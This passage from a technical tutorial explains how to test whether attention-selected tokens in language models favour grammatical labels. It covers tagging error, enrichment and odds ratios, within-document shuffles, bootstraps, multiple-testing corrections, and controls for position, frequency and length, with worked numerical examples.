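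Such differences can change a result. The sentence about the tired animal has five content words out of twelve under Universal Dependencies. Fehlauer and colleagues used Penn-style tags and counted verbs as content words. Under that rule, "did" and "was" also count, for a total of seven. Researchers also have to decide whether "noun" includes proper nouns, which have their own tag in both schemes. Making these decisions before looking at the selected tokens keeps researchers from choosing definitions that favour the pattern they hope to find.

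Dependency labels need the same care. SpaCy's English parser was trained on a different corpus with different relations, so Padovani and colleagues had to convert its output before scoring it. Its LAS of 61.5 on child-adult speech therefore reflects the conversion as well as the parser's mistakes. They also tested DiaParser, which uses a transformer's attention weights as one of its inputs. Its labels would be a poor choice here, because attention would help produce the same labels it is compared with.

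### When the tagger makes more errors on selected words

Tagging errors that are equally common in the selected words and the comparison set usually make a real pattern look weaker. Suppose nouns make up 30 per cent of the selected words and 20 per cent of the comparison set, a true enrichment of 1.5. A tagger that finds 95 per cent of nouns but also labels 20 per cent of all other words as nouns would label 42.5 per cent of the selected words and 35 per cent of the comparison set as nouns, an enrichment of only 1.21.

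Uneven errors can create a pattern from nothing. Let *p* be the true share of nouns, *s* the share of nouns that the tagger finds, and *f* the share of other words that it wrongly labels as nouns. Then

$$\text{observed share} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose that 20 per cent of words are nouns in both sets and that the tagger finds 95 per cent of them in both. The only difference is that it wrongly labels 1 per cent of other words as nouns in the comparison set and 6 per cent among the selected words:

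| | Comparison set | Selected words |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns labelled as nouns | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19.0% | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19.0% |
| Other words labelled as nouns | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% | 0.80 × 0.06 = 4.8% |
| Observed share of nouns | 19.8% | 23.8% |

The enrichment ratio is 23.8 divided by 19.8, or 1.20, although nouns are no more likely to be selected than other words. The tagger correctly separates nouns from other words 98.2 per cent of the time in the comparison set and 94.2 per cent of the time among the selected words, so neither accuracy figure would raise suspicion. Collecting more text would only make the false result look more certain.

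The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023) compared taggers on newspaper text and a fan wiki, and found that accuracy fell mainly on words the taggers had not seen in training. A selection rule that favours uncommon words therefore also favours the words a tagger is most likely to get wrong. The wrong tags can be disproportionately noun tags. *Metrical Tagging in the Wild* (2021) corrected the tags on 50 random lines of English poetry, found an accuracy of 72 per cent with the common-noun tag overused, and judged the tags too unreliable for further experiments.

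### Checking the labels

The most direct remedy is to hand-check random samples of selected and unselected words, without showing the annotator which is which. The samples give separate estimates of *s* and *f* for the selected words and the comparison set, and rearranging the formula then recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{s - f}$$

This is (0.238 − 0.06) / (0.95 − 0.06) for the selected words and (0.198 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) for the comparison set. Both equal 0.20, so the enrichment disappears.

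The samples have to be large enough to show the difference. If each sample had 500 words, about 400 in each would not be nouns, and the tagger would mislabel about 24 of those in the selected sample and 4 in the other. With 20 words in each sample, the expected numbers would be about 1 and 0. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), which examines how language models handle German articles, checked 20 examples from each of 12 combinations of gender and case. SpaCy's labels were right 83 per cent of the time overall and about 70 per cent in the genitive. A score of 70 per cent on 20 examples has a standard error of about 10 points, so the check could reveal serious problems but not small differences. The study also compared its results with those from cleaner sets of examples and reached the same conclusions.

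Hand-checking can also reveal errors that a rule could fix. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) faced the same labelling problem with tokens that a classifier, rather than attention, had picked out of a model's internal vectors. An audit of Stanza's output found nine recurring types of error, and the researchers corrected the major ones and excluded doubtful cases from the statistics. In an enrichment test, corrections and exclusions have to apply to both the selected words and the comparison set, since cleaning only the selected words would create another uneven error.

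Repeating the analysis with a second tagger is an easier check. If the enrichment disappears, tagging errors are a likely cause of the original result. If it remains, tagging errors could still explain it when both tools were trained on the same treebank, as Stanza and UDPipe can be, because they may make the same mistakes. Where a suitable treebank exists, running the model on its sentences is a better check because its labels don't depend on a tagger.

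## Measuring enrichment and testing it against chance

Once each word has a label and a mark showing whether the rule selected it, the rest of the comparison is counting. Suppose a set of documents contains 20,000 words, with punctuation marks counted as words, as in treebanks. A rule selects 2,000 of them, and the nouns divide as follows:

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 560 | 3,440 | 4,000 |
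| Other words | 1,440 | 14,560 | 16,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

### The enrichment ratio and the odds ratio

The enrichment ratio is a label's share of the selected words divided by its share of the comparison set, which is all the words the rule could have selected. Nouns make up 28 per cent of the 2,000 selected words and 20 per cent of the comparison set, so their ratio is 1.40. The selection contains 560 nouns, while a random selection of the same size would contain 400 on average. A ratio below 1 means that the label is depleted, or less common among the selected words than in the comparison set.

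This ratio has a ceiling. Nouns are a fifth of the words, so their ratio cannot exceed 5, and if a rule selected half of all words, no label could exceed 2. The odds ratio has no such limit. It compares the odds of selection for nouns with the odds for other words:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{560 / 3{,}440}{1{,}440 / 14{,}560} = 1.65$$

The rule selected 14 per cent of nouns and 9 per cent of other words, so it was 56 per cent more likely to select a noun. The odds ratio is 1.65, which readers often take to mean "65 per cent more likely", overstating the difference.

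Biologists and corpus linguists worked out most of the logic of enrichment testing for other purposes. A biologist with a list of genes that respond to a drug may use overrepresentation analysis to test whether more of them belong to one functional category, such as DNA repair, than chance would predict. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) dates this method to 1999. Corpus linguists look for keywords, words that are unusually frequent in one collection of texts compared with another. *From key words to key semantic domains* (Rayson, 2008) applied the keyword calculation to part-of-speech tags. It found 17 tags whose frequency differed between the 2001 election manifestos of two British parties, Labour and the Liberal Democrats, at a significance threshold of 1 in 10,000.

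Rayson warns that the two collections being compared must not overlap. A significance test should therefore compare selected words with unselected ones, even though the enrichment ratio uses the whole comparison set. Treating the 2,000 selected words and all 20,000 words as separate samples would count the selected words twice and understate the evidence.

### How often chance would produce the gap

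A null model describes what a random selection would look like. The simplest one draws *n* words from a comparison set of *N* words, *K* of which are nouns, and treats every possible set of *n* words as equally likely. The probability of drawing exactly *x* nouns follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each bracket gives the number of ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number. For the sentence about the tired animal, with 12 words, 2 nouns and 2 words drawn, the formula gives a 1-in-66 chance of drawing both nouns. The p-value in Fisher's exact test is the sum of the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The test treats *n* and *K* as fixed, which suits a rule that always selects the top 10 per cent.

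With large counts, a normal approximation is easier to calculate:

$$z = \frac{k - nK/N}{\sqrt{n\,\frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\frac{N-n}{N-1}}}$$

Here *k* is the observed number of nouns, and *z* is how many standard deviations *k* is from the expected number. In the example, the gap is 160 nouns and the standard deviation is 17.0, so *z* is about 9.4. Under this null model, a gap that large would occur far less often than once in a billion selections.

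Keyword software often uses a log-likelihood statistic instead. The usual formula, Rayson's, adds terms for only two of the table's four cells, those that count the word itself. The other two cells contribute almost nothing when the word is rare, but they matter for common grammatical labels. Nouns are a fifth of this text, and their statistic is 64.1 with two cells and 82.4 with all four.

### Choosing the comparison set

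Suppose it now turns out that the rule removes punctuation before it ranks the words, and that 3,000 of the 20,000 words are punctuation marks. The rule could never have selected them, so they do not belong in the comparison set. Taking them out changes every figure except the counts of nouns:

| | All 20,000 words | 17,000 eligible words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nouns in the comparison set | 20.0% | 23.5% |
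| Expected nouns among 2,000 selected | 400 | 471 |
| Enrichment ratio | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Odds ratio | 1.65 | 1.31 |
| *z* | 9.4 | 5.0 |

Of the 160 extra nouns in the original result, 71 were there only because the rule excluded punctuation. The remaining 89 are evidence that the rule favours nouns over other eligible words.

If the rule could have selected punctuation but always ranked it low, the punctuation should stay in. Its absence from the selected tokens would then be a finding about attention, and 1.40 would be the correct ratio. The 1.19 ratio would still be worth reporting, because avoiding punctuation is a different result from preferring nouns to other words.

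For the same reason, the comparison set excludes first tokens, special markers and any text beyond the model's length limit if the rule cannot select them. For a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which keeps 2,048 earlier tokens at each position, the comparison set is the tokens available at that position. If fewer than 2,048 are available, the model keeps them all, so there is no selection to test.

Biologists have long had trouble choosing a comparison set. Tools for analysing gene lists often use the whole genome, although an experiment detects only some genes. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* (De Oliveira, dos Santos and Feltes, 2026) warns that this makes p-values too small. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 186 articles. In 95 per cent of the over-representation analyses, the researchers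 used an inappropriate comparison set or did not describe one.

A comparison set can also be too small. Some tools drop every gene without a functional label. When Ziemann and colleagues restored these genes, the number of significant categories rose by 31 to 94 per cent in six of seven datasets, and from 8 to 54 for one set of categories in the seventh. Morphological features raise the same issue, since words such as "because" have none. Dropping those words means testing whether the rule favours plurals among words that carry a feature, rather than among all words.

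### Testing all tags at once

The chi-square test asks whether the whole distribution of tags differs between selected and unselected words, and researchers also use it to compare the tag profiles of two attribution methods. For each cell of the table, the test takes the squared gap between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, then divides it by *E*:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

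Cramér's V converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, where *r* and *c* are the numbers of rows and columns. Suppose that the rule in the example favours nouns and otherwise selects at random from the eligible words:

| Class | Eligible | Selected | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 4,000 | 560 | 471 | 1.19 |
| Verbs | 2,600 | 288 | 306 | 0.94 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 1,950 | 216 | 229 | 0.94 |
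| Function words | 6,500 | 720 | 765 | 0.94 |
| Others | 1,950 | 216 | 229 | 0.94 |

Chi-square is 25.2 when the cells for unselected words are included. With five classes, the statistic has 4 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least this high about 5 times in 100,000. The test of nouns alone gives a much smaller p-value, about 5 in 10 million, because the chi-square test spreads its sensitivity over all the classes. The chi-square test suits a researcher who has no particular label in mind, but its approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about 5, as they easily can for interjections or other rare tags.

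Cramér's V is only 0.038, partly because the rule selects a small share of the words. If it selected half of them with the same enrichment ratios, V would rise to 0.105. Researchers therefore cannot compare V between studies whose rules select different shares of the text.

The rule in this example does not distinguish between verbs and function words, though from the last column of the table it may seem to select against both. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so an excess of nouns lowers the combined share of everything else. The shortfall in verbs is small here, with a *z* of −1.2, but the same shares in a corpus ten times as large would give −3.7.

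With nouns removed from both sets, verbs are 20 per cent of the selected words (288 of 1,440) and 20 per cent of the eligible words (2,600 of 13,000). The rule selected 14.0 per cent of nouns and 11.1 per cent of each other class. These figures do not settle whether the rule favours nouns or avoids all the other classes equally, because both descriptions fit the same counts.

### Summing attention weight instead of selecting words

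Some researchers skip the selection and add up the attention weight that each tag receives. Vig and Belinkov used this formula for each head in GPT-2 small:

$$P_\alpha(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(x_j)=\text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The sums run over every sentence *x*, every attending position *i* and every position *j* that it can attend to. 𝟙 equals 1 if the word at *j* has the tag and 0 otherwise. The result is the tag's share of all the attention, so no cut-off is needed, and a weight of 0.60 counts for more than a weight of 0.06.

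Dividing this share by the tag's share of words gives a rough enrichment ratio, but, like column totals, it favours earlier words. It is better to divide by the share the tag would receive if each position spread its attention evenly. In "The dog chased a small cat", without the first word, the nouns receive 50 per cent of the attention and make up 40 per cent of the words, which gives a rough ratio of 1.25. Even attention would have given them 45.5 per cent, mainly because "dog" comes early, so the corrected ratio is about 1.10.

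Vig and Belinkov compared each head with the average over all heads. This comparison shows which heads are unusual, but a tag that every head selected more often than chance would not stand out.

Fisher's test and the chi-square test require counts, so they do not apply to summed weights. Multiplying the shares by the number of words to produce counts would give the test an artificial sample size. The resampling methods described below work for both weights and counts.

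### Why words in a text are not independent draws

The tests so far treat each selection as an independent random draw. But in an article about an enzyme, the word "enzyme" recurs, and a rule that selects it once will probably select it again. The tests can then count a single preference as twenty observations. Fisher's exact test has the same problem, as Bestgen (2017) points out in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences*. Its calculation is exact, but it still assumes that the draws are independent.

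Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, which is the true variance of a result divided by the variance it would have if the draws were independent. If each document contributes *m* selected words, the design effect is approximately

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between selected words from the same document. Here it measures how much more alike they are, in being nouns or not, than the document's overall share of nouns would predict. Even a weak correlation matters. With 20 documents, 100 selected words in each and a ρ of 0.03, the design effect is about 4.

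A design effect of 4 doubles the standard deviation and halves each *z*, from 9.4 to 4.7 for all words and from 5.0 to 2.5 for eligible words. The 2,000 selected words then provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. For eligible words, the p-value rises from about 5 in 10 million to about 1 in 80. Dividing the chi-square statistic by 4 gives 6.3, and chance alone would produce a larger value about 18 per cent of the time.

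Corpus linguists have shown how far word-level tests can go wrong. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and compared each word's frequency in them. If he had assigned individual words at random, the squared gap between observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count, would have averaged about 0.5. For the ten most common words it averaged 18.76, which implies a design effect of nearly 40. Part of that figure may be due to chance, because he made only one split.

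Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, repeated a similar split 500 times with fiction texts and tested 3,302 words. When there is no real difference, a valid test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time, below 0.10 about 10 per cent of the time, and so on. The p-values departed from this pattern for 57.6 per cent of words with the chi-square test and 65 per cent with log-likelihood. With three tests that treated each text as one observation, they departed from it for only 3.6 to 4.8 per cent of words. When the researchers assigned individual words to the two sets instead of whole texts, the chi-square test no longer gave p-values that were too small.

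One of their examples is the name "Matilda", which appears 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women. The chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only 5 of the 409 texts, and one novel contains all 408 of the men's uses. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

Stricter thresholds do not solve the problem. Bestgen (2014), in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, shuffled texts among five collections 10,000 times, used a significance threshold of about 2 in a billion, and discarded words concentrated in one part of a collection. Only about ten of the shuffles should have produced any significant words, but all of them did, with an average of 170 words per shuffle.

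These experiments compare different texts, but an attention study compares selected and unselected words from the same documents. A document with many nouns adds nouns to both groups, so much of the variation that Kilgarriff measured cancels out. The remaining variation comes from repeated words and from documents in which the selection rule favours nouns more or less than usual. The design effect for an attention study could therefore be far below 40, but researchers have to estimate it from their own data.

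### Shuffling selections within each document

A shuffle test replaces the formula with simulated random selections. Keeping each shuffle within a document preserves two facts about that document: its share of nouns and the number of words selected from it. The steps are:

1. In each document, list the eligible words with their labels and count how many the rule selected.
2. Add up the selected nouns over all documents. This is the observed count.
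3. In each document, draw the same number of eligible words at random, without drawing any word twice. Add up the nouns over all documents.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles that produced at least as many nouns as the observed count, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value for enrichment.

We can also test for depletion by counting the shuffles whose noun count is at least as far from the average, in either direction, as the observed count. The average noun count over all shuffles is also a better expected count for the enrichment ratio.

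This expected count can differ sharply from the one for the pooled text. Suppose the 17,000 eligible words come from news reports and conversations, and the rule applies one attention threshold to the whole collection:

| | Eligible words | Nouns | Selected words | Nouns expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 8,000 | 2,560 (32%) | 1,500 | 480 |
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,440 (16%) | 500 | 80 |
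| Total | 17,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 560 |

The expected count is now 560, the same as the observed count. The ratio of 1.19 would arise only because the rule selects more words from news reports, not because it selects nouns at a higher rate than other words within any document. Shuffling across the whole collection would not reveal this.

Within a document, though, the shuffle still treats every occurrence of a word as a separate choice. If a rule selects "Matilda" all 408 times in one novel, the test counts 408 decisions when there may have been only one. Researchers can instead shuffle distinct words, keeping all occurrences of each word together, or shift the whole pattern of selected positions along the document by a random distance, which preserves runs of neighbouring selections. They can also shuffle only among words of similar frequency and position, to control for those two factors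 as other explanations of the pattern.

### Resampling whole documents

A bootstrap over documents estimates how much the enrichment ratio would vary if the researcher had collected other documents of the same kind:

1. From a collection of *D* documents, draw *D* documents at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every drawn document intact, with its labels and selected words.
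3. Add up the selected nouns and divide by the number expected from the within-document shares. This gives one enrichment ratio.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and sort the ratios.
5. The middle 95 per cent of the ratios form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

A document with an unusual topic now enters or leaves each bootstrap sample as a whole, so its repeated words no longer count as independent evidence. Dividing the variance of the bootstrap ratios by the variance from the word-level formula gives an estimate of the design effect. In the running example, the word-level formula gives an interval of about 1.12 to 1.26 for the ratio of 1.19. A design effect of 4 widens it to about 1.04 to 1.34.

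Lijffijt and colleagues also calculated p-values from a bootstrap. Bestgen objects that their procedure does not resample under the null hypothesis, and recommends permutation tests on whole texts. A confidence interval avoids this objection because it describes the uncertainty of the estimate, which doesn't require simulating the null hypothesis. But an interval based on 20 documents deserves little trust, since Lijffijt and colleagues limited their recommendations to collections of at least 100 texts each.

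The shuffle tests whether the selection could be random within these particular documents, while the bootstrap addresses whether the preference would extend to similar documents. *Statistical inferences*, a draft chapter on the analysis of language data, draws the same kind of distinction between conclusions about the groups in a study and conclusions about other groups like them. If a rule favoured nouns strongly in three documents and not at all in the others, the shuffle might give a very small p-value even though the bootstrap interval includes 1.

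Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests because collections of texts do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language. This is a serious objection to a bootstrap over documents chosen for convenience. It is a weaker objection to the shuffle, which is not used to draw conclusions about other texts.

### Correcting for many labels

If a researcher tests each of the 17 Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags at the 5 per cent level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 58 per cent, assuming independent tests. Testing every tag in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads requires 2,448 tests, of which about 122 would be significant by chance.

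The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 17 tags, the threshold becomes 0.05/17, or about 0.003. The noun result with a design effect of 4 has a p-value of 0.012, so it would be significant as a single planned test but not as one of 17.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.045 and 0.30, three results are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, two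 under Bonferroni and four without correction.

Shuffling can also correct for testing many labels. In each shuffle, the researcher calculates a *z* for every label and records the one furthest from zero. An observed *z* is significant if it is further from zero than 95 per cent of these recorded values. This method accounts for correlations between labels, such as the tag DET and the relation det.

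Bestgen tried a version of this correction, with a much stricter error limit, on five national varieties of English. The number of significant words fell from over a thousand to 31, and even "color" was no longer significant for American English. A few words concentrated in single texts can raise such a threshold for every other word. Dividing each label's gap by its own standard deviation across the shuffles reduces this problem.

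The number of shuffles limits all these corrections, because 10,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below about 0.0001. The Bonferroni threshold for 2,448 tests is about 0.00002, so a researcher would need about 49,000 shuffles before any result could pass.

The correction for multiple tests should count labels with no selected words. For example, if interjections are in the comparison set but the rule selects none, they still count as a test. Ziemann and colleagues found that some biological software leaves out categories with no genes in the selected list, which makes the correction too weak. Wijesooriya and colleagues found no correction at all in 43 per cent of the biological analyses they examined.

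### Tiny effects in very large samples

For a given enrichment ratio, *z* grows with the square root of the amount of text. Suppose a researcher repeats the example with 17 million eligible words and 2 million selected ones, and finds a ratio of only 1.02. The word-level *z* is 16.7, more than three times its value in the small collection, where the ratio was 1.19. With a design effect of 4, it is still 8.4. The preference for nouns is almost certainly real, but it amounts to one extra noun for every 213 selected words.

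Kilgarriff argues that this is unavoidable, since language is never random and enough data will almost always show it. With a billion supermarket trips, he says, an analyst could probably show that buying cat food is related to buying shoe polish, because hot weather, shopping hours or income would be enough to link them. The p-value is therefore little help in judging whether a grammatical preference is large enough to matter.

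Effect sizes such as the enrichment ratio do not grow with the sample. Gabrielatos and Marchi make this argument for keywords in *Keyness*, since ranking keywords by significance can depend on the size of the collections. A researcher can also decide in advance on the smallest ratio that would be interesting, for example 1.10, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it. The interval of 1.04 to 1.34 excludes 1 but fails this stricter test because it extends below 1.10.

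### What to report

Software for gene lists offers a useful model. For each category, *paraORA*, a tool from 2026, reports the number of selected genes in it, the sizes of the category and the comparison set, the odds ratio, and the p-value before and after correction. A study of attention-selected words should give the equivalent figures and describe how the words are grouped:

- **Comparison set:** its size, what it leaves out and why. In the example, it has 17,000 words after the removal of 3,000 punctuation marks that the rule could not select.
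- **Counts:** the number of selected and eligible words for every label, including labels with none selected. These allow readers to recalculate the ratios or merge categories.
- **Effect size:** the enrichment ratio or odds ratio, with a confidence interval from resampling documents.
- **Significance:** the null model, the number of shuffles, whether they stayed within documents, and the p-value.
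- **Documents:** how many there are, how many selected words each contributes, and the estimated design effect.
- **Number of tests:** every label, head, layer and selection rule that the researcher tried, including those that showed nothing, and the correction used.

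## Ruling out position, frequency and other explanations

In the 20,000-word example, the rule selected 560 nouns, 89 more than a random draw from the 17,000 eligible words would contain on average. A significance test can show that this excess is too large to be chance, but not that the model responds to nouns as nouns. Nouns also tend to be rarer, longer and harder to predict than other words, and they occur in different places. A model that responded to only one of these properties, known as confounds, could still attend to more nouns than expected by chance.

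### How other properties imitate grammar

Transformers favour some positions regardless of which words occupy them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that early tokens' advantage in text-generating models grows with depth, because later tokens attend to earlier ones that already carry information from still earlier ones. Many models also encode distance in a way that favours nearby tokens, which counteracts this advantage. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), the combination often gives a U-shaped profile, in which the two ends of a text have the most influence. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues found a preference for both early and recent tokens across the attention heads of GPT-2 models of several sizes.

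Because of word order, a preference for certain positions also produces a preference for certain labels. For example, undivided column totals favour subjects. Similarly, a head that always attends to the previous token, like the one Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small, will favour determiners and adjectives whenever the attending word is a noun.

Frequency is harder to separate from grammar because function words are common. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes a head whose attention to tokens correlated at −0.97 with their frequency in the corpus. It attended to words such as "Washington", "email" and "offers", while most other heads in its layer attended to punctuation and very common words. A part-of-speech test would probably show more nouns than expected for the first head and fewer for the others, but frequency might explain both results.

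Predictability is also linked to word class. After "depends", the word "on" is almost certain, but thousands of nouns could follow "the". *Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers* (2023) found that models attend less to an unexpected token when they compute that token's representation, particularly in higher layers. A selection rule that counts the attention tokens give themselves could therefore rank unpredictable nouns too low.

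A rule that adds up the weights of a word's pieces tends to favor longer words. The average weight is lower in a long text, so a fixed threshold selects a larger share of a short one. If the short texts were headlines full of nouns, nouns would be over-represented. Shuffling within each document removes this effect of text length, as it did for the news reports and conversations.

### Matched random words

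One remedy is to compare the selected words with random words that resemble them. Suppose the rule in the example leans towards uncommon words. A researcher sorts the eligible words into three frequency bands, counts how many the rule selected from each band, and draws the same numbers at random:

| Frequency | Eligible words | Nouns | Selected words | Nouns expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
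| Common | 7,600 | 380 (5%) | 720 | 36 |
| Medium | 5,400 | 1,620 (30%) | 680 | 204 |
| Rare | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 17,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 540 |

Nouns make up 28 per cent of the selected words, 27 per cent of the frequency-matched random words and 23.5 per cent of all eligible words. Matching for frequency therefore lowers the enrichment ratio from 1.19 to 1.04. Frequency accounts for 69 of the 89 extra nouns. The remaining 20 could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation of the noun count in this design is about 17, and allowing for repeated words would increase it.

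Researchers can also calculate a separate ratio within each band, which is called stratification. This can reveal effects that cancel out in the total, as could happen if the rule selected too many nouns among rare words and too few among common ones.

If the frequency bands are wide, nouns may still be rarer than verbs within the rare band, so a preference for rare words could still look like a preference for nouns. If the ratio keeps falling as the bands get narrower, frequency probably explains more of the pattern than the first comparison removed. With narrow bands, no English noun is common enough to match "the", so matching cannot show whether a model does not select "the" because it is an article or because it is common.

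Matching on several properties at once quickly leaves few words in each group. Three frequency bands, ten positions, five levels of predictability and three word lengths make 450 groups, averaging 38 eligible words each. Matching within each of 20 documents as well would make 9,000 groups, averaging fewer than two words each.

### Regression with and without grammar

A regression can handle many properties together by assuming that their effects combine in a simple way. For a rule that either selects a word or does not, a suitable model is

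$$\log\frac{P(\text{selected})}{1-P(\text{selected})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{frequency} + \beta_2\,\text{position} + \beta_3\,\text{surprisal} + \beta_4\,\text{length} + \gamma\,\text{noun}$$

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so unexpected words have high surprisal. The last variable is 1 for nouns and 0 for other words. Raising *e* to the power γ gives the odds ratio for nouns compared with other words of the same frequency, position, surprisal and length. In the example, controlling for the three frequency bands alone reduces the odds ratio from 1.31 to about 1.07.

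The researcher fits the model with and without the grammatical variables, then uses both versions to predict selections in held-out documents. If the grammatical variables improve these predictions, they contain information that the other properties do not. The control variables need a suitable form, however, because a straight line cannot represent a U-shaped effect of position. It is safer to divide the text into many short stretches and estimate a separate effect for each.

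Studies of human reading are a good guide to which controls to include. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) tests whether the layer at which a language model's prediction settles on a word helps to predict how long people spend reading it. Its baseline includes word length, frequency and the product of the two, for the current word and the two words before it. It also includes position in the sentence and how predictable the current and previous words each are from the word before. The variables for earlier words matter in attention studies too, since a head may attend to a word because of its neighbour.

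The same controls can remove an effect in one group and leave it in another. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used a model of eye movements to generate texts that were easier or harder to read. For native speakers, the effect on reading time disappeared after controlling for word length and the share of people who know each word. Second-language readers still took longer to read the harder texts after the same controls.

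Regression cannot easily separate the effects of two properties that almost always occur together. If nearly all the nouns in a collection are rare and nearly all the other words are common, the data contain little evidence about which property attracts attention. The estimated effect of being a noun is then very uncertain, so a non-significant result does not show that grammar has no effect.

Editing the text can separate properties that normally occur together. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads in Pythia models that attend from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that clarifies its meaning, such as "friendly". The researchers moved the clue further away by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Some heads attended to the last inserted word, usually a common preposition such as "of", and the study suggests they may respond to frequency. The researchers also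 replaced the clue with a noun or a verb. In the 410-million-parameter model, a few heads attended to the clue whatever its part of speech, though they seemed to prefer nouns to verbs. Someone who only counted the parts of speech these heads attended to could have found a preference for nouns and missed their broader tendency to attend to the clue.

Averaging can reduce the influence of position without a regression. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) scored the importance of words in stories and averaged the scores over positions in the model's input window. Content words still had a higher median score than function words in all three models. This makes position a less likely explanation for the difference, but the comparison does not control for frequency.

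### Length control in two studies

In *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) trained a model to predict how strongly people infer "not all" from "some". People make this inference more readily from "some of the cookies" than from "some cookies", so the researchers tested whether the model attended more to "of" in this construction than elsewhere. Unlike a plain transformer, their model passed BERT's word vectors through another network, then used a single set of attention weights to combine the results into one vector for the sentence.

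Sentence length alone could have produced the expected result. If attention were spread evenly, "of" would receive a weight of 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.04 in a 25-word one. If "some of" were more common in short sentences, its "of" would therefore have a higher average weight. To rule this out, Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 128 sentences that contained "of" at least twice. They rescaled the weights of these words to add up to 1 within each sentence, so weights of 0.06 and 0.02 would become 0.75 and 0.25 regardless of sentence length. The "of" in "some of" still received more attention than the others.

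This controls for length but not for the neighbouring word. The model gave "some" much more weight than other words in the same position, and the network had already mixed information between neighbouring words. The extra weight on "of" could therefore be partly due to the "some" next to it. A comparison with "of" in phrases such as "some kind of", where the two words are not adjacent, would help to test this.

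Schuster and colleagues also compared sentences in which the phrase with "some" was the subject with sentences in which it was not. They expected early words to receive more attention when it was the subject. To keep "some" itself from causing the difference, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others. They also limited the analysis to the 1,028 sentences of at most 30 tokens, which happened to equalise the average lengths of the two groups. As expected, early words received more attention when the phrase was the subject. Early words had higher weights than later ones in both groups, which they attribute partly to short sentences, because these divide the attention among fewer words and contribute only to the early positions.

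Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, used regression for the same purpose. They told ten models that a user believed a claim and then asked whether the user believed it. The correct answer was always yes, but the models often answered no when the claim was false. The researchers measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the false claim. This share was higher on average when a model answered incorrectly, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten models.

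A longer claim would receive a larger share even if the model spread its attention evenly. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression for each model with two predictors, the claim's length in tokens and whether the answer was wrong. The difference remained significant in the same nine models, but it was often smaller:

| Model | Raw difference in attention share | Difference at equal claim length |
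|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.033 | 0.0288 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.022 | 0.0154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.006 | 0.0059 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000 | 0.0003 |

Length explains about 30 per cent of the difference in Qwen 3.5 27B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B. The regression controls only for length, so other explanations remain possible. For example, false claims with rare names might both attract more attention and cause more errors.

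### When attention totals follow word counts

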